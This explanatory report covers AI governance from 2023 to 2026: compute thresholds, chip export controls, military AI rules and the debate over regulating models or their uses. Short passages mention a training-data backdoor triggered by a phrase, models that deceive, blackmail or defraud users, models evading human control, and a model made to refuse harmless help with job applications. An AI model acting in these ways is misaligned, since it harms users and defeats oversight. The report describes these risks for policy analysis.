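Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

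Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the figures for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the US government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. A model of the same size would reach the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 41 trillion.

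Developers whose models cross the EU threshold must test them and reduce their risks, whereas crossing the American threshold mainly triggered a duty to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the 10²⁶ threshold's effect in federal law, though state laws on frontier models later adopted it.

The same calculation helps determine who is responsible for a model after someone changes it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The firm then owes duties only for its own changes. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the retailer fine-tuned that model on 100 million tokens of old loan records, it would use about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/150,000 of the original computation. The retailer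 would therefore be the provider of a high-risk credit-scoring system but not of the model.

This result is sensible for paperwork, since thousands of firms make small changes to models and few could document the original training. It is less satisfactory for safety, because someone could make a model considerably more dangerous while staying far below the one-third line. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern models while they are running, finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in protections, though controls outside the model can survive.

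### Four kinds of threshold

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier models that set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. He then asked a group of scholars for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) identified four kinds of threshold that a law might use.

| Kind of threshold | Example | When the figure is known | Main weakness |
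|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Small firms can build influential models, and large firms may only be experimenting |
| Cost | Training computation or money spent | Can be estimated before training | Predicts risk poorly |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Experts do not agree on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | The developer may not know, especially if the model is open |

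Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to start with the aim of the law. A threshold based on business size may suit a law meant to spare start-ups, while a test of hacking ability is more relevant to one meant to prevent cyberattacks. Lawmakers then have to ask when the relevant figure can be known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. To show why checking matters, the group pointed to New York, where letting companies decide for themselves whether an AI law covered them led to widespread "null compliance".

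Training computation does well on these practical questions. Developers estimate it when they budget for a training run, there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm it. A test score comes too late for some purposes, such as requiring a developer to take care with its training data, because it is available only after training.

Training computation does much worse as a measure of danger. A model that predicts protein structures may take far less computation to train than a chatbot and still matter a great deal for biological weapons. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Better algorithms also let developers get the same ability from less computation each year, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Training computation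 also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training computation alone, and that it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Some of the experts who commented on their draft wanted a stronger defence of compute thresholds and others wanted a firmer rejection, but all agreed that the flaws were significant.

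### Distillation and computation after training

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose a developer uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 70-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²), or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the EU threshold.

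The AI Act partly addresses this problem, since one of its recitals counts the computation spent on generating synthetic training data. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the teacher's text adds around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That brings the total to about 6 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. The total would cross the threshold only if the regulator also counted the teacher's own training. But then every model trained on a large model's output would be presumed to pose systemic risk, including a tiny one that could do little more than sort customers' emails.

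How serious this is depends on how much ability passes from teacher to student. The Stanford experiment with LLaMA is a reason for caution, because a cheap copy can imitate a stronger model's style without matching its abilities. A developer with more money and full access to the teacher can presumably do better. The threshold does not distinguish these cases, but a test of the student's abilities would.

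Computation spent after training is harder to account for. A model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and picks the best. A model with 405 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes around 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, while a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take a thousand times as much. The second approach may solve a problem that the first cannot, but the model's training compute is the same, and so is its legal position under the threshold.

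Ansari finds that the EU threshold and the revoked American one both ignored the computation a model does while running. In Ansari's illustration, which is not based on an experiment, an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with extra computation while running. Such a model would be a factor of ten below the EU threshold. Someone has to pay for the extra computation every time the model is used this way, which limits casual misuse more than it limits a company or a government with its own data centre.

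The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission place a model in the upper tier whatever its training computation. The Commission can consider test results, the size of the dataset and the number of users, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a model that the threshold misses. This is close to the filter that Bommasani and colleagues recommended, since models on both sides of the threshold can be examined more closely. But someone has to notice a model below the threshold first, and its provider has no duty to run the tests that would bring it to the panel's attention.

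Regulators could also watch models while they run. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. One person rated most of them alone; a second rater checked only seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. None of the twenty was adequate against a technically capable state that ran the model itself. Measures that depend on a cloud company's cooperation are also much less effective when people download a model and run it on their own machines.

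## Chips, military use and economic power, 2022–2026

Export controls on chips limit who can assemble large amounts of computing power, so they take effect before compute thresholds, which apply to what a developer does with that power. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration blocked American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The package also covered design software and chipmaking machines, because a country with its own advanced factories would not need to buy American chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, later described the chips it wanted to keep China from making as "critical for military advantage", though most of the buyers are civilian companies.

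### How a chip control works

The Bureau starts with the performance of the chip. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 5,000. The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then produced the A800 for China, which had the same processing speed but a slower connection, so the rule did not cover it.

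CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the Bureau for relying so much on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. The Bureau also underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*, and began measuring performance relative to a chip's size as well. Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed just under the new limits.

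US export controls depend on the buyer as well as the chip. The strictest rules cover Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, a group of more than twenty that includes China. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that exporters also need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre is. American law can also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there depend on American software and equipment.

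If a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the Bureau refuses the licence unless the exporter gives it a strong reason not to, while case-by-case review gives the exporter a real chance of approval. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably by changing the review policy, without changing the list of restricted chips.

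### The diffusion rule and its replacement

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing to the whole world. Close allies would have had fairly free access to chips, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and the near-ban on China would have stayed. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the aim was both to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries and to deny adversaries what they needed to train advanced systems. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would have extended export law from hardware to trained models.

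Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* adds that the Bureau warned companies the same day that using certain Huawei chips could break American export law. The formal withdrawal took another eighteen months. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

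The administration then relaxed the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth from presumed denial to case-by-case review. These chips include Nvidia's H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the 2022 limit. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.

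Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the new policy to a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. President Trump said in December 2025 that the government would receive a quarter of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

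Under the January rule, a Chinese company could apply for H200s for a site in Shanghai and expect case-by-case review, but the Bureau would presume denial if the same company wanted them for a site in Malaysia. The company could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre in Malaysia. Many people saw this as a gap in the Bureau's legal powers, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to fill it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill.

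The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without waiting for the bill to become law. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems because the Bureau considers them less of a security threat. This is a rare case in which the chip rules depend on how the buyer uses the computing power.

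Morrison Foerster gives the cut-off for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100- or H200-class chips. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The limit is therefore low enough to cover a serious training project but high enough to allow a good deal of ordinary business.

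The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. The rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable", so disputes over past contracts seem likely.

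Congress wanted to go further, and in July 2026 lawmakers moved three export-control bills into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Chip Security Act would ensure that exporters can check where their chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. By October, the House and the Senate's armed services committee had each approved a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and was still a bill at that point. It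 keeps chip controls on China but exempts foreign companies' factories there, which spares the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, according to *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외* (홍, 2026).

### Have the controls worked?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026, updated in November) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It used satellite images to identify which buildings were running, from signs such as blurred fans and parked cars, and estimated their power use from the cooling equipment. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put its computing power at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least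 2028 and attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to export controls.

Horinger uses about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while a server full of real H100s draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China can tolerate some of this inefficiency. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes an enormous expansion of its power supply. But extra electricity doesn't help much if Huawei cannot make enough chips.

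*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips would by then do about nine times as much computation per gigabyte of memory.

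*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This implies a much wider gap than Epoch's figure of 25. Both sources find a gap, but its size is less certain. CFR also warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s would equal about 37 Horingers. Under the January rule, Nvidia could ship that many only after shipping six million to American customers.

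The main objection to the controls is that they push China to replace American chips sooner. CSIS's *Export Controls* grants that American sales had slowed China's own chip development for some years, which suggests that ending them would speed it up. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX has published benchmark results in which its newest chip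 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, though Nvidia has newer chips.

Chinese developers may still prefer American hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will train on Western chips when they can get them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American curbs, but Huawei has an interest in saying so.

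Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Supporters of the controls can point to this shortage, while critics can reply that many of Huawei's customers would probably have bought from Nvidia and are now paying for Huawei's next generation of chips. Both seem right, but about different periods. The controls have probably limited China's computing power in the mid-2020s. It is much harder to judge whether they also bring forward the date when China no longer needs American chips, since Beijing wanted self-sufficiency well before 2022 and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without the controls.

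### Why civilian AI laws leave out military use

Export controls apply to civilian buyers for military reasons, while civilian AI laws do not cover the armed forces. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its recitals give two main reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force because it already governs how states fight.

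The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same image-analysis system to an army and a police force, it must comply with the Act for its police sales. If an army lends an exempt system to civilian rescuers after an earthquake, the Act applies to that use.

Other agreements also separate civilian from military AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not cover national defence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The panel can presumably study a commercial model's hacking ability as a civilian risk, but it has no mandate to examine how an army uses that ability. The Assembly deals with military AI separately, and in December 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on it.

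### What governs military AI instead

The laws of war apply whatever technology an army uses. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, and most states have accepted a duty to review the legality of new weapons before using them. These laws don't specify how to test a model whose behaviour varies with the wording of a prompt, so governments have added their own policies.

The most detailed American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, and developers must test them under realistic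 conditions.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to the military unit that licensed a language model to search an adversary's networks. It also would not apply to a program that only recommends targets to an officer, unless the program formed part of a weapon system. Yet an officer with a long list and little time may accept most of the recommendations.

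In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. These states pledge to conduct legal reviews, train the people who use military AI systems, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and has no inspectors. An early version included a provision for states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text omits it.

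The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. A similar number backed a fuller blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and both the United States and China declined.

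The UN weapons talks reached their own deadline in November 2026, at a five-day review conference in Geneva. At the start, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. But the decision needed consensus, and by Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the supporters gave up the word "protocol", then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. they proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

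The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold writes for an organisation that promotes international law and is plainly disappointed, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Supporters of a treaty could go to the General Assembly, which needs only a majority and voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations on these weapons. But a treaty written there might not bind the states with the most advanced weapons, since they could refuse to join.

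### Commercial models and military risk

*Mind the Gap*, whose contributors work at the AI Now Institute and Signal, argues that separating civilian from military rules misses a danger in the commercial models themselves. In 2024, policymakers worried mainly that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The paper considers this risk largely hypothetical and the use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets the more immediate problem.

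The argument starts with the data used to train commercial models, huge amounts of text and images that include personal information people never offered for military purposes. A model can retain some of this information, and an attacker can recover parts of the training data by querying the model, without having the weights. An army or its enemy could then use a commercial model to help work out who someone is, where they live and whom they know. Export controls on weights would not prevent this when anyone can use the model online. Compute thresholds would not either, since a small model can also hold personal data.

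An army that fine-tunes a publicly available model for battlefield use also takes a risk, because an adversary can study the original for weaknesses and may be able to exploit them in the military version. *Mind the Gap* concludes that developers may have to remove personal data from training sets, and that armed forces may have to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models.

Researchers have repeatedly extracted training data from models, but the evidence linking foundation models to actual targeting was thinner in 2024. The paper's main examples of harm are the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which it acknowledges are not foundation models, and several of its commercial examples are proposals or advertising. By 2026 the use of commercial models in war was no longer in doubt, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and reports of AI-assisted targeting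 in Iran. The paper's claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data has become much harder to defend, as has its dismissal of the weapons that worried policymakers.

The US government took the opposite view in October 2024, the month the paper appeared. A national security memorandum from President Biden directed agencies to adopt the most advanced models, with safeguards, because a rival might otherwise do so first. The memorandum was not written as a reply to the paper, but it supports an argument against keeping military and commercial models apart, since a military that builds only its own models may end up with much weaker ones. That argument does not address the concern about personal data, because a government could buy commercial models and still require developers to remove personal information from them.

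### Market power and national compute

States also gain economic power from AI, and much of that power depends on a few companies. American export controls on AI chips have force because a buyer cut off from Nvidia has no equally good supplier. Johnson's report on the November chip rule notes that the US Department of Justice has opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, so the government is investigating the same market power that its export controls rely on.

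Competition law allows a company to be dominant but prohibits it from abusing that position, for instance by penalising customers who also buy from a rival. It also lets authorities block mergers that would reduce competition. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. They found that developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and that such deals could make it harder for rivals to get computing power. Investigations like these take years, and they are designed to examine prices, choice and entry to the market, not to decide how much economic power one country should hold.

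Competition law can serve strategic ends. In September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of an earlier takeover. The timing alone does not show that the case was weak.

Governments also invest in computing capacity directly. China's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme builds data centres in its western regions, where power and land are cheaper, to serve the richer east. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the programme aimed for 300 exaFLOPS of national capacity in 2025. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had reached 788 exaFLOPS by June of that year. The two figures are not comparable, because the target counts 32-bit operations and the June figure counts 16-bit ones, which chips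 perform much faster.

The size of the US lead over China in computing capacity depends on the measure. Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that gave the United States about 70% of the world's AI computing power in 2025 and China about 15%. The gap is smaller in the electrical capacity of all data centres, which *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts at 56 gigawatts for the United States and over 24 for China. It also notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its controls properly without a better count, and proposes that it require companies to identify their customers.

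Europe has less computing power and has chosen to subsidise more. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large public-private data centres for training advanced models. These could help universities and start-ups that can't afford a big cloud contract. If the data centres use Nvidia chips, Europe will still depend just as much on an American chip designer, though less on American cloud companies.

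### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power, also discussed limits on its use. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for officials to contact each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. These arrangements don't restrict what either country may build.

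The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

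A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima and both governments recorded in their written summaries that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise Bessent described would cover far more, including the choice of targets in an ordinary air campaign, but it rests on his account alone. The wording also matters, because an officer who approves a computer's target list after a few seconds is involved in the decision, as Bessent put it, but may not have much of the control specified in China's account.

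## The dispute over regulating models or uses, 2023–2026

Export controls determine who can buy advanced chips, but they put no duties on an American company that trains a model with chips it already owns. Since 2023, American lawmakers have argued over whether the law should impose such duties or apply only once someone uses a model. The EU settled the same argument with a compromise that regulates both models and their uses. Congress had passed no general AI law by December 2026, so much of the American argument took place in the states, especially California.

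### The case for regulating uses

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep-learning team, compares AI to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't make it safe for all three, so the law regulates the finished products. Ng argued in 2024 that a California bill on frontier models made the mistake of regulating the technology. He does not oppose all duties on developers, however. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that in 2023 he urged Congress to require more transparency from large platforms, although he dismissed the risk of human extinction as "sensationalist".

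Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the argument a more technical basis in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model is not given. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Propaganda raises the same difficulty because a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and then add the misleading context by hand.

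Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as the scanners that already catch phishing emails regardless of who wrote them. They accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their argument is mainly about misuse, in which they include students cheating on homework as well as malicious acts. They think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents.

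Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is about the pace of change. According to a summary in Curl's *AI Policy and the Legal System*, the essay holds that AI's effects on society, like those of electricity, depend more on how people adopt it than on new inventions. If adoption is slow, regulators have time to see which uses cause harm and respond. This is more reassuring about economy-wide changes, such as job losses, than about an attack that needs only one capable user, who doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the model.

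### The veto of SB 1047

The bill Ng opposed, SB 1047, passed California's legislature in 2024 and covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain events that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages if they failed to. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that companies would have had to be able to turn off models under their direct control.

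Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

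These objections call for different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, lawmakers need to examine more models, which still means regulating development. If the problem is that the law burdens basic functions, they should look at uses instead. The second objection seems overstated, because SB 1047's duties concerned catastrophes and fell mostly on developers. A shop using a large model to answer customers' emails would not have had to write a safety plan, though it might have paid a little more for the model.

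Newsom accepted much of the opposing case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "Safety protocols must be adopted". According to Fortune (2024), he then convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

### The case for regulating development

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best when the danger comes from the user. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that other dangers, such as a model's tendency to deceive people, may arise during training, and that users can rarely detect them. The user may even be the victim, and rules on how people use a model would do little to protect them from a model that blackmails or defrauds them.

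Developers also have evidence that nobody else has. Suppose an attacker plants text in a model's training data that makes the model misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears in its input. A bank could test the finished model for months without trying that phrase. The developer can search the training data, examine the weights and train the model again. It may still miss the problem, but the bank has hardly any chance of finding it.

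Another advantage is that fixing one model can protect the many products that inherit its flaws. If a thousand companies use a model through its developer's servers, the developer can correct a flaw for all of them at once. This advantage mostly disappears with open models, because each company that has downloaded the weights has to install the corrected version itself.

Some harms cannot be undone. Curl and Rozenshtein cite physical injury and election interference, and add that a viral fake or a cyberattack can do its damage before a court or regulator has time to respond. They also acknowledge that lawmakers who act early have to predict the harm and may restrict too much.

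Safety engineers have been working on a similar division. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" safety for the traditional assessment of a system where people will use it, such as assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns what a frontier model might do in any setting, such as evading human control. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agreed with many of their points but thought that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system level, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, so the disagreement is largely about how many there are.

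### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both sides' starting point and propose regulating the company that develops frontier models. They doubt that rules on uses are lighter than rules on models. HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that had a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill's definition included small decisions leading up to a larger one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might therefore have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it determines who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, and although they say the bill exempted small businesses, a larger employer would still have had the problem.

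They also object to compute thresholds because these don't count the computation a model uses while it runs. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in the month SB 1047 was vetoed, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Developers could avoid a law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities by not looking for those abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that safety testing creates much the same incentive, because a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

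Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would instead cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research and development. They compare AI companies to banks, where regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its own controls fail. Regulators can approve drugs separately because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

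Supervising the company would cover several risks that rules about models miss. A rival state might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might use a powerful model only internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, in which case the danger depends on the staff and software around it. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if a capable agent can consult a weaker model that knows how to make a pathogen.

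This approach also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, with extra reports before major decisions.

A developer might try to escape the proposed law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, which the law would not cover. They admit they have no very good answer beyond a large investment in making society more resilient.

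### Two harms compared

Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They advise lawmakers to start with a particular harm and then consider seven things about any proposed measure:

- whether it prevents harm or responds to it;
- whether it strengthens defenders or restrains attackers;
- whether it concentrates power in a few companies or governments;
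- how blunt it is;
- whether anyone can enforce it;
- whether it gives responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply;
- whether regulation is the right tool at all.

Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool built on a language model, and the tool shortlists 25% of male applicants but only 15% of equally qualified women. The employer can find this gap in its own records, and the firm that built the tool can adjust the tool. The model's developer has neither the applications nor the job description. It would also struggle to choose a standard of fairness for every customer, since researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which conflict.

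A rule on the model could also block harmless uses. A cautious developer might make the model refuse to discuss job applications, which would stop people from using it to improve their own CVs. It is easier to enforce a rule on the employer, which is a known company whose decisions American discrimination law already covers. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a wider disagreement between people who want entirely new laws for generative AI and people who would adapt existing ones. Hiring is a good case for adapting them. But rejected applicants rarely learn how a tool ranked them, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that lawsuits serve people badly when they can't afford a lawyer or when each person's loss is small. These problems are a reason to require the employer and the tool's supplier to test the tool before it is used.

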